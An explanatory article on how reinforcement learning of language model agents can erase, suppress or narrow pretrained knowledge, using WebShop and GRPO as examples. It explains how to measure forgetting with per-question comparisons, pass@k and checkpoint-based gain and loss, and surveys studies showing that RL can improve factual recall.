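# Preserving pretrained knowledge when language model agents are trained with reinforcement learning

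## What pretraining supplies and what reinforcement learning changes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. An agent is a language model that can also act through software, which sends its output to a search engine, a website or another program and feeds the result back as new text. Most agents get their general knowledge from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning (RL), which has the agent attempt tasks and makes the attempts that earn reward more likely. RL adjusts the same weights (the numbers inside the network) that store what the model learned in pretraining, so it can damage that knowledge as well as make it easier to use.

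### What a shopping agent has to know

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are "good in rain weather", have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent types a query, reads a page of results, opens products, selects a colour or size and clicks Buy. Buying ends the episode, and a program computes a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is the share of the conditions (requested attributes, options and price limit) that the product satisfies, multiplied by a factor for being the right type of product. The sneaker request has four conditions, so an agent that finds the right shoe but doesn't select the colour gets 0.75.

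One of the four conditions is the hidden attribute "waterproof", which does not appear in the instruction. The agent needs enough common sense to connect it with rain. It also needs search habits, such as rewording a query after a first attempt. A human shopper who wanted blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high followed a first search with "66 x 66 blackout shades", since listings often abbreviate measurements. The trained agent searched once, bought from the results and scored 0.2. Familiarity with formats also helps, because the WebShop prompt in *ARLArena* (2026) lists the actions currently allowed and requires the model to put its reasoning and its chosen action inside separate tags.

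The agent can learn other things only from this particular shop or from someone who has used it. For example, the search box works on only one type of page, the search engine ranks products by matching words, and an option counts only if the agent selects it before buying.

Yao and colleagues used human demonstrations to train the part of their agent that chooses buttons, once starting from a pretrained model and once from random weights. Without pretraining, the success rate fell by nearly two thirds. Their model was small and had only about a thousand demonstrations, and more demonstrations can make up much of the gap. In *ZeroHero* (2026), Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues trained agents of 5 to 50 million parameters, without general pretraining, on a WebShop catalogue of 1,000 products. On the smallest set of demonstrations, the agents completed 0.8–3.4% of tasks. On the largest, with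 42,579 recorded decisions, the 10-million-parameter agent completed 56.8%. Another agent of that size, trained on about half as many decisions and then with RL, reached 67.2%, compared with 70% for the expert that supplied the demonstrations.

The expert was a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, so the small agents gained some pretrained knowledge from it indirectly. Still, the result shows that an agent can shop well with almost no other knowledge, so a high score on the training task is not evidence that training preserved the model's broader knowledge.

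### The training stages

Pretraining only teaches a model to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training (everything after pretraining), Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A pretrained Llama model gave the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model answered in a sentence and gave the dates of both terms.

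Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction objective but applies it to example responses. The model learns to reproduce a good answer or a good sequence of actions given the matching prompt.

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people, or now often other models, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. The language model then generates its own responses, and RL makes high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy of the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

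*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "RL with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a checking program. The program compares a final answer with the correct one, runs tests on code or, in a shopping task, checks the purchase. It is harder to fool than a learned reward model, but it measures only what someone programmed it to measure. The WebShop reward, for example, does not measure whether the agent still knows unrelated facts, such as who was president in 2006.

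RL also changes what an agent sees. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025), a survey of the field, formally contrasts agentic RL with ordinary RLHF, in which the model sees one prompt, gives one response, and the episode ends. An agent acts over many steps, sees only part of the state of the world, and changes that state by acting. If training makes an agent stop opening product descriptions, it also stops encountering situations in which the ability to read one would help.

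*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its family of open models of the same name. The 32-billion-parameter version was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected data ("midtraining"), and then trained to handle long documents. These stages took about 47 days, compared with about nine for SFT, DPO and RLVR together. The team later extended the RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps, and scores on reasoning tests were still rising when the run ended.

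Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks post-training mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. Lambert considers the core open question to be whether RL at much larger scale also teaches new abilities. In either case, developers have pretrained abilities to protect, because any new abilities would share weights with the old ones.

Papers on RL often call the checkpoint they begin from the "base model" even when it has already had SFT and preference training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), for example, uses the term for Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. Here, "pretrained model" means a model trained only to predict text, and "starting model" means the checkpoint from which an RL run begins. Comparing an RL-trained model with its starting model cannot reveal what earlier post-training had already removed. Even a pretrained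 model may have been trained on data in the format used later in post-training. The Olmo team, for example, deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining.

### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RL with verifiable rewards. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task by the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses or actions. Each attempt, including all its actions and observations, is called a rollout. The WebShop run in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) used typical settings: 16 tasks per training step, 8 rollouts per task, at most 15 actions per rollout, and a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure.

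Suppose two of the eight rollouts for the sneaker task succeed. The average reward is 2.5. Subtracting it leaves +7.5 for each success and −2.5 for each failure. GRPO in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 4.33:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and the eight advantages sum to zero. Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range in one round.

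This kind of credit assignment doesn't separate good actions from bad ones within a rollout. If a failed rollout contained an excellent query followed by a careless click, training makes both less likely. Over many groups of rollouts, good queries should still become more likely, because they appear more often in successes, but training does little to preserve a useful habit that rarely decides the outcome.

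If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that if k of G rollouts succeed, the update equals the average direction that favours the successes over the failures, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. With eight rollouts, that factor is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.33 when one succeeds, and 0 when all succeed or all fail.

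Unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this probability is less than 1% if the model solves the task half the time, 43% if it solves it nine times in ten, and 66% if it solves it one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous across the 215,608 mathematics problems in the Big-Math dataset.

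RL gives no learning signal on tasks the model always fails or always solves, and this matters for pretrained knowledge. If the model has a relevant fact but never acts on it in any sampled rollout, RL has no success to reinforce. If the model already solves a task every time, the reward does not protect that ability, and updates from other tasks can degrade it until the model starts to fail. Training can then correct the failures, but only if the task is still in the training set. The training set never included tasks for most of what the model learned in pretraining.

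Small auxiliary rewards can also create a learning signal when every rollout in a group fails, but a less useful one. The WebShop run above also subtracts 0.1 for an invalid action. If that penalty is added before normalisation, a group with seven clean failures and one failure with an invalid action gives advantages of about +0.38 and −2.65. A group with seven successes and one failure gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. The model is therefore trained at full strength on action formatting but learns nothing about shopping from that task.

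### How far a model has moved

Researchers usually express the change in a model's behaviour as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under P to their probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

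The order of the two distributions matters. Say the starting model looks for rain shoes in one of two ways, half the time by putting "waterproof" in the query and half the time by reading product descriptions. After RL it uses the query method 90% of the time. The distribution has gone from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), and the two divergences are:

KL(trained || starting) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

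KL(starting || trained) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

The gap between the two divergences widens as the trained model stops using the second method. At (0.999, 0.001), KL(trained || starting) is still only 0.69, close to its upper limit of log 2, while KL(starting || trained) has risen to 2.76. KL(trained || starting) averages over the trained model's behavior, so a method that model has almost stopped using contributes little. KL(starting || trained) grows without limit as an old method vanishes, because it averages over the starting model's behavior, which still includes that method.

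Work on forgetting uses KL divergence in both directions. The usual RL penalty, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, is KL(trained || reference), which developers estimate from the trained model's own samples. Shenfeld and colleagues measure drift as KL(starting || trained). SFT amounts to minimising KL(data || model), which heavily penalises near-zero probability on any example in the data. Writers call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but the labels depend on which distribution the writer treats as the target, so writing out the order is safer. A KL figure also describes behaviour only on the prompts used to measure it.

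### Four things that can happen to an ability

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Researchers usually cite a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen, on the small neural networks of the time, for its discovery. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, quotes an early description of it as a recognised feature of "connectionist models with distributed representations", meaning networks that spread each piece of knowledge over many shared weights.

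A test score can fall without forgetting in this strong sense. An ability is *erased* if different prompts, more attempts and brief retraining all fail to bring it back, and *suppressed* if any of them succeeds. For example, a shopping agent might stop writing "waterproof" in its queries but still answer correctly when asked what kind of shoe suits rain. An ability is *narrowed* if the model still succeeds but by fewer methods, which matters only when a task needs one of the abandoned methods. RL can also make an ability *easier to reach*, so that a model that used to succeed once in fifty attempts now succeeds on most first tries. Measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, help distinguish some of these cases.

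WebShop gave an early example of RL narrowing an agent's behavior. After RL was added to imitation learning, the average episode fell from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and the agent made fewer searches and looked at fewer products. Yao and colleagues described it as more "greedy". Average reward alone would have hidden this change, because the overall score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100. The score for selecting the right options fell from 45.2 to 38.9, and the rate of fully correct purchases slipped from 29.1% to 28.7%. These were small models from 2022, so present-day agents may behave differently.

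In Olmo 3, a more recent case, it is hard to tell whether RL erased knowledge or suppressed it. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 33.1 after SFT, 37.0 after DPO, 31.9 after RL and 30.9 after a longer RL run. Between DPO and the end of the longer run, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.0 to 80.6, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 85.2 to 86.4. The fall on PopQA is far larger than the variation between repeated evaluations, which averaged about 0.16 points. It could reflect erasure, but suppression is at least as plausible. Recall had risen by almost four points during DPO, which seems unlikely to have taught the model many new facts, so PopQA probably measures, in part, how readily a model produces facts it already has. Distinguishing the two explanations would require different prompts,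 repeated samples or a little retraining.

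## Measuring what a training run has kept and lost

Measuring what a model has lost requires a record of what it could do before training. The basic procedure is to run the starting model on a fixed set of tests, including tests of abilities unrelated to the training task, and to keep every answer as well as the scores. During training, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) at regular intervals, gives each one the same tests and compares the results problem by problem.

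Prompts, sampling temperature, length limits and the scoring program all affect the scores, so they need to stay the same across tests. Testing the starting model at least twice is worthwhile because the difference between its scores shows how much they vary when nothing has changed.

A model that learns very little during a training run will usually also forget very little, so a low measure of forgetting is more informative alongside a measure of learning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared how much those with the same score on the new task had forgotten.

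### Choosing the tests

Shenfeld and colleagues measured retention in language models with MMLU, HellaSwag, IFEval, HumanEval, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns). Developers of agents often add a function-calling test such as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each of these benchmarks covers a fairly small area.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
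|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Pick the right option in exam questions from 57 subjects | Recalling a fact without seeing it among the options, or using it unprompted during a task |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, often an everyday scene | Specialist knowledge and planning |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | Whether the content is correct, and what a vague request means |
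| HumanEval | Write short Python functions that pass tests | Debugging, large programs and other programming languages |
| BFCL | Choose the right software function and fill in its arguments | The background knowledge that tells an agent what to look for |

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) assigned 28 existing benchmarks to abilities in three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They trained models on legal or medical data and measured the change relative to each starting model's score. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 0.7% on IFEval, but its score for working in other languages fell by 16.4%, a loss that the first two tests alone would not have shown.

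Default behavior can shift even further. After SFT on legal data, the rate at which Gemma models attempted tasks with incomplete instructions fell by 54.9%. Their answers also became 39.3% less wordy, which many users would welcome, and Thede and colleagues accept that some of the drift they measure is a trade-off rather than a loss. Most of their experiments used SFT and DPO, with only a small GRPO comparison, so the results are better evidence of what standard tests miss than of how often RL causes this damage.

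Besides the standard tests, an agent needs at least one test of free recall, such as PopQA, and some questions written for its job. A developer training the shopping agent could ask it which materials keep out rain, without giving it options to choose from, and then give it shopping tasks that depend on the same fact. If only the shopping results get worse, training has not erased the fact.

### Answers that turn from right to wrong

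A model can forget some facts without lowering its average score if it learns others. If it forgets one president and learns another, its accuracy stays the same, but anyone who asks about the first president gets a wrong answer. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) therefore compares models' answers to each question before and after training. It counts changes from right to wrong as forgetting and changes from wrong to right as "backward transfer".

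Most of their questions were multiple-choice, so some of the changes came from luck. To correct for this, they assumed that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. With four options, there is then one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. If the model's guesses before and after training are independent, the expected share of changes in each direction from luck alone is:

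(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (number of options − 1)

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 18% of answers turning wrong and 8% turning right. The formula gives a correction of 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, so the corrected figures are 16% and 6%. (The paper's own example has the same two accuracies and 10% of answers turning wrong. The paper reports a corrected figure of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.) Neither assumption is quite true. A trained model probably makes many of the same guesses as the model it came from, and where it does, the correction subtracts too much.

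Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models, using 12 public benchmarks that divide into about 100 smaller tests. The table gives some of their corrected totals as percentages of all questions. The last column gives the share of questions the starting model knew, corrected for guessing, which is the most it could have forgotten.

| Trained model | Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Most it could lose |
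|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | RL | 1.3 | 1.4 | 79.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning training with RL | 5.4 | 10.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | Further pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct (7B) | Post-training with GRPO | 21.4 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | SFT on mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 |

The coding model shows why losses and gains need separate counts. They nearly cancel, so its average accuracy hardly changed, although it got wrong about one in eight of the questions that the starting model had answered correctly. INTELLECT-2 forgot and gained almost nothing, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that training had barely changed it. The table can't be used to rank training methods, because the models differ in size, data and starting point. The comparisons for QwQ and the Qwen mathematics model also start from pretrained models, so they cover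 all of the post-training.

Losses also differed between subjects, which the totals don't show. QwQ-32B lost 1.5% of answers in mathematics, 13.2% in "knowledge" and 15.7% in "culture". Those labels are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks, on sports and on film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and reading comprehension. Harmon and colleagues also grouped the tests partly by whether they showed similar patterns of forgetting, which would make the categories look more distinct than they are.

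Words for severity also have different meanings in different studies. In the later conference version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) call forgetting "moderate" when 10–20% of all answers change from right to wrong. Thede and colleagues call it "moderate" when a score falls by 5–10% of its original value.

### Success rates and pass@k

Right-to-wrong counts treat each problem as solved or unsolved, but a model that samples its answers may solve the same problem on some attempts and not on others. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

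pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k approximates coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

If the starting model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is about 99.9%. If the trained model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%. The trained model scores higher with up to six attempts per problem, and the starting model scores higher with seven or more.

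Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions only because they are averages over many problems. For any single problem, pass@k rises with p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, for every k. Pass@1 gives equal weight to every percentage point of improvement in p, while pass@64 depends mostly on whether p is close to zero. A developer who keeps the success rate for each problem can calculate either measure later. Researchers disagree about whether RL generally shrinks coverage, the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts, but some runs clearly raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64.

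Putting an observed success rate straight into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual alternative is to take n attempts, of which c succeed, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Even a good estimator can't show that a model has lost an ability, because a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts still has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Large k is also useless on multiple-choice tests, since eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time.

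### Gains and losses during a run

A comparison of the first and last checkpoints misses anything the model learned and then lost along the way. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, introduced a measure that includes it, as part of their experiments on replaying successful rollouts. For each prompt it uses the success rate at the start, the best rate at any checkpoint so far, and the current rate:

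attained gain = average of (best − start)

unrecovered loss = average of (best − current)

net change in pass@1 = attained gain − unrecovered loss

Here is the calculation for four prompts at the end of a run:

| Prompt | Start | Best | Final | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
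| Average | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.30 | 0.225 |

The net change is 0.30 − 0.225, or 0.075. The model improved a great deal on some prompts, but losses cancelled out three quarters of the total gain, so the net change alone makes it look as if the run achieved little.

Unrecovered loss includes both skills the model learned during the run and then lost, as on prompt B, and abilities it had before the run began, as on prompt D. The second kind matters more to someone trying to protect pretrained knowledge. Inherited loss measures only that kind, by counting the amount by which each prompt's final rate falls below its starting rate. Only prompt D ended below its starting rate, so the average inherited loss is 0.5 / 4, or 0.125. The other 0.10 of unrecovered loss is skill the model gained during the run and then lost.

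Losses can be large in real runs. Shen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a standard form of GRPO. Pass@1 rose from 23.7% to 34.4%. This net change of 10.7 points combined an attained gain of 28.2 points with an unrecovered loss of 17.5. Pass@64 fell from 77.3% to 68.8%.

The best rate depends on which checkpoints the developer tests. Testing more checkpoints can raise this rate but never lower it, so losses from two runs are comparable only if both runs used the same testing schedule. A developer can also use saved checkpoints to count the problems that at least one of them solved, which helps in deciding whether to attempt a repair.

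### False losses and hidden losses

Sampling noise can look like forgetting. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question on a four-option test correctly, then between two single-attempt runs of the unchanged model, an average of 24% of answers go from right to wrong and 24% from wrong to right. The correction for guessing removes only about 5 points, which leaves apparent forgetting of almost 19%. Real models are usually more consistent than this, and the 1.3% for INTELLECT-2 suggests that noise was small in that comparison. Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times, and found that their measure correlated closely with a stricter one that counts only questions on which two runs agree.

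Small tests need particular caution. HumanEval, for example, has 164 problems. If a model fails ten problems it solved before training and solves four it failed before, its score drops by 3.7 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18% of the time.

Measuring loss against a model's best checkpoint tends to overstate it, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose a model's true success rate on a prompt is 50% at all ten checkpoints, and a developer estimates it from eight attempts at each. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 76%, so the model will appear to have lost about 26 points even though it hasn't changed. With 160 attempts per checkpoint, the false loss is still about 6 points.

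Shen and colleagues remove this bias by splitting the 160 attempts into two random halves. They use one half to pick the best checkpoint and the other to estimate its success rate, then swap the halves and average the results. They repeat this for 100 splits. The method sometimes picks the wrong checkpoint, which makes the estimated loss too small on average. A clearly positive estimate is therefore good evidence of real forgetting.

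For individual prompts, they use an exact test of whether neighbouring checkpoints differ by more than chance would explain. With eight attempts at each checkpoint, even a fall from six successes to two could be chance. With 160 attempts, a success rate near 50% has to change by about 11 percentage points for the test to flag it. The test allows a false alarm rate of up to 5%, so it could flag about 50 of 1,000 unchanged prompts.

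A model can also appear to have lost knowledge when only the format of its answers has changed. Harmon and colleagues asked models to end with a line such as "Answer: B", because the scoring program looked for the letter. Some models trained on code gave the number printed beside an option instead of its letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. The Qwen mathematics model sometimes produced stray text in several languages, and Harmon and colleagues attribute most of its 21.4% loss to poor adherence to the prompt. In the conference version, they also used a language model to find the answers. Failing to follow the format is still a problem for an agent whose actions must take a fixed form, but it is not a loss of facts. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to read a sample of the answers that were right before training and wrong after it.

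A prompt can also suit one model better than the other. When Harmon and colleagues gave pretrained models the same chat-style prompt as instruction-tuned ones, models with extra pretraining on code appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Much of this apparent loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples, so they used examples for all pretrained models. This created another imbalance, because in the 2025 version the pretrained models answered MMLU without writing out their reasoning, while the trained models reasoned first. Most of the "mathematics" category comes from MMLU, so part of the large gains in that category (22.5% of answers for QwQ-32B) probably comes from the difference in prompts.

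It is safer to test the original and trained models with several prompts and report two comparisons, one using the same prompt for both models and one using the best prompt for each. If the trained model does worse in the first comparison but equally well in the second, training has probably suppressed the ability rather than erased it.

Tests may hide forgetting if the model saw them in pretraining. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this has made RL look safer than it is. They point to an earlier study of vision-language models that used test datasets two to seven years older than the model. For their benchmark, they chose five image-and-text datasets released between May and October 2025. They favoured tasks on which the model, before RL, scored poorly and gave low probability to the words of the correct answer. Models trained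 with RL on these tasks one after another forgot earlier ones.

Their selection rule suits their question of whether a model keeps the skills that each round of RL teaches it, but it suits pretrained knowledge less well because a model can't lose knowledge it never had. A model may also give the correct answer a low probability because the question is hard or the answer format is unusual, rather than because the material is new. To measure the loss of pretrained knowledge, a developer needs questions the starting model has not seen about facts it knows. Rewording old test questions is an easy way to get them, and Thede and colleagues include reworded versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If training leaves a model's score unchanged on the original questions but lowers it on the reworded ones, memorised answers may be hiding a loss of knowledge.

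## How reinforcement learning changes factual recall and problem-solving strategies

Olmo 3's score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell during RL aimed mainly at reasoning. When researchers reward recall itself, models give more correct answers, even about facts that never came up during RL, probably because they had already stored many of these facts but rarely produced them. The effect of RL on problem-solving strategies is less clear. It makes some existing habits more common, but researchers disagree about how often it also adds new abilities.

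### Rewarding correct answers to factual questions

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The models answered single-fact questions closed-book, without documents or a search engine. They were prompted to reply with one short answer and no reasoning. A larger Qwen model graded the replies, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training made eight passes through the questions, with five attempts at each question per pass.

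The questions came from PopQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SimpleQA, which is deliberately difficult. To make sure that training had not simply taught the test answers, Yang and colleagues had a language model compare each test question with the most similar training questions. They removed the test question if the model judged that any of them asked for the same fact.

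The study compared RL with three other methods. SFT trained the model on the correct answers. DPO trained the model to prefer the correct answer to its own most frequent wrong one. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) sampled five answers per question, fine-tuned the model on one of the correct ones, and repeated this with the updated model. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models.

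| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| RFT | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| RL (GRPO) | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

RL raised scores by an average of about 27% in relative terms across all 12 combinations of model and test, or about 36% without SimpleQA. Its lead over the other methods depends heavily on the test. On Natural Questions, RL gained ten times as much as SFT. On PopQA, SFT achieved about 80% of RL's gain, and for the Qwen model the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other. A different RL algorithm, PPO, gave similar results on Natural Questions. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improved from 34.6% to 49.6% on the same test.

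The true gains are probably somewhat smaller than those measured by the grading model. People regraded 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after it to check the grading model. It never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 of the 56 correct answers from before RL, compared with 5 of the 64 from after it. Accuracy in this sample therefore rose by 8 points according to the human grades and by 14 according to the grading model's. The sample is too small for a reliable correction, but RL seems to have taught the models both to recall more and to phrase answers more recognisably.

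### Evidence that the facts were already there

Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before RL and counted how many were correct. They then measured how often RL fixed questions the starting model got wrong under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. On Natural Questions, RL fixed about 52% of these failures when 9–16 of the 128 samples had been correct, and about 84% when at least 65 had been. When none had been correct, it fixed 6–13%.

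RL could not have taught the models these answers directly, because the training questions did not ask for the same facts. The repair rate also rose steeply with the number of correct samples, as one would expect if RL made answers that the model already produced occasionally more likely. Pass@k results also support this explanation. After RL, one or two attempts did as well as 16 or 32 had before. By 256 attempts, most of the gap between the models before and after RL had closed.

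Sample counts are imperfect evidence of what a model has stored. A model may have stored a fact that appears in none of its samples, and a single correct sample may be a lucky guess. For example, 256 guesses at a politician's birthplace could cover most of the large cities in the country. The repairs are stronger evidence than the hits at large k because greedy decoding allows only one answer, although some repairs could still be better guesses.

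The most useful training questions were those the model hardly ever answered correctly. Yang and colleagues made training sets of equal size from questions with different success rates and measured how much of the gain from the full training data each set produced. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples, which made up about 18% of the full data, produced 83% of the gain. Questions with 3–64 correct answers produced 70%, and those with 65 or more produced 31%. These percentages are not separate shares of the gain, because each set can teach much of the same general improvement. A mixture of the two harder sets matched the full gain.

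GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly once in 200 attempts. Over 40 training attempts, it has an 18% chance of at least one success, even if it doesn't improve. A lone success in a group of five gets an advantage of +2, while each success in a group with four gets only +0.5. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 59% of its groups contain five correct answers and therefore provide no training signal. A developer who filters out every question that the model failed in a preliminary test may be discarding the most useful ones.

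SimpleQA shows the limit of this advice. Yang and colleagues attribute its lack of improvement to sparse rewards, since the starting models answered only about 4% of its questions correctly. Sparse rewards are probably not the whole explanation, because training on the other question sets, where rewards were plentiful, improved recall on each of those sets but did little for SimpleQA. Models of this size may lack many of the facts it tests.

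### Reasoning towards a fact

Most current agents reason before they answer, and that alone helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on Natural Questions. The model answered 24.6% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 30.7% with it. After RL training on TriviaQA that rewarded only the final answer and its format, its score on Natural Questions rose to 34.9%.

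On TriviaQA itself, exact matches with the reference answer rose by 27.1 points. The gain was only 9.9 points on a looser measure, which extracts the answer from the response and checks whether it contains the reference answer, so nearly two thirds of the 27.1-point gain came from tidier answers. Gains on other tests were smaller, at 2.1 points on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and a statistically insignificant 0.6 on SimpleQA. SFT on the starting model's own successful reasoning helped less, raising scores by 3.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.8 on Natural Questions.

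The reasoning grew slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, but did not visibly improve. In many of the cases that training corrected, the model just named the right answer earlier. RL may therefore have made the facts easier to produce, as it did in the experiments without reasoning, more than it taught the model to search its memory.

Searching may matter more when facts belong to a hierarchy. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, give the example of code 57.95 in ICD-9-CM, a classification of diagnoses and medical procedures. A reasoning model went from the chapter to the range 57.0–57.99 and then to the correct entry, the replacement of a urinary catheter. An ordinary instruction-tuned model guessed directly and was wrong.

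The comparison covered eight pairs of released models, each with an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model. One prompt asked for only the answer, and a structured prompt told the model to work through the hierarchy first. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the pairs on MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test about medical codes.

| Pair | Instruct, direct | Reasoning, direct | Instruct, structured | Reasoning, structured |
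|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.2 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 58.0 |

The structured prompt cut the gap between the DeepSeek models from 23.7 points to 7.5. The prompt supplied a method but no facts, so the instruction-tuned model must already have had much of the knowledge it seemed to lack. The gap can also shrink because the reasoning model gets worse, which is partly why the instruction-tuned model overtook the reasoning model in the Qwen pair. Prompts helped less where there is no formal hierarchy to follow. On PopQA, the gap between two Qwen2.5-32B models fell only from 13.4 points to 6.5.

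Released models differ in more than their RL, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They searched a large collection of text to estimate how often each question's subject and answer occur together. They then trained Qwen3-8B with RL on questions that it could not answer and whose subject and answer never occurred together. The test questions covered common facts involving different kinds of relationship, and the model had failed to answer these too. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 1.0% after SFT on the same training questions. Accuracy started at 0% because they chose test questions the model had failed in three runs. An unchanged model might get a few right on another try, but the low SFT result suggests that this effect was small.

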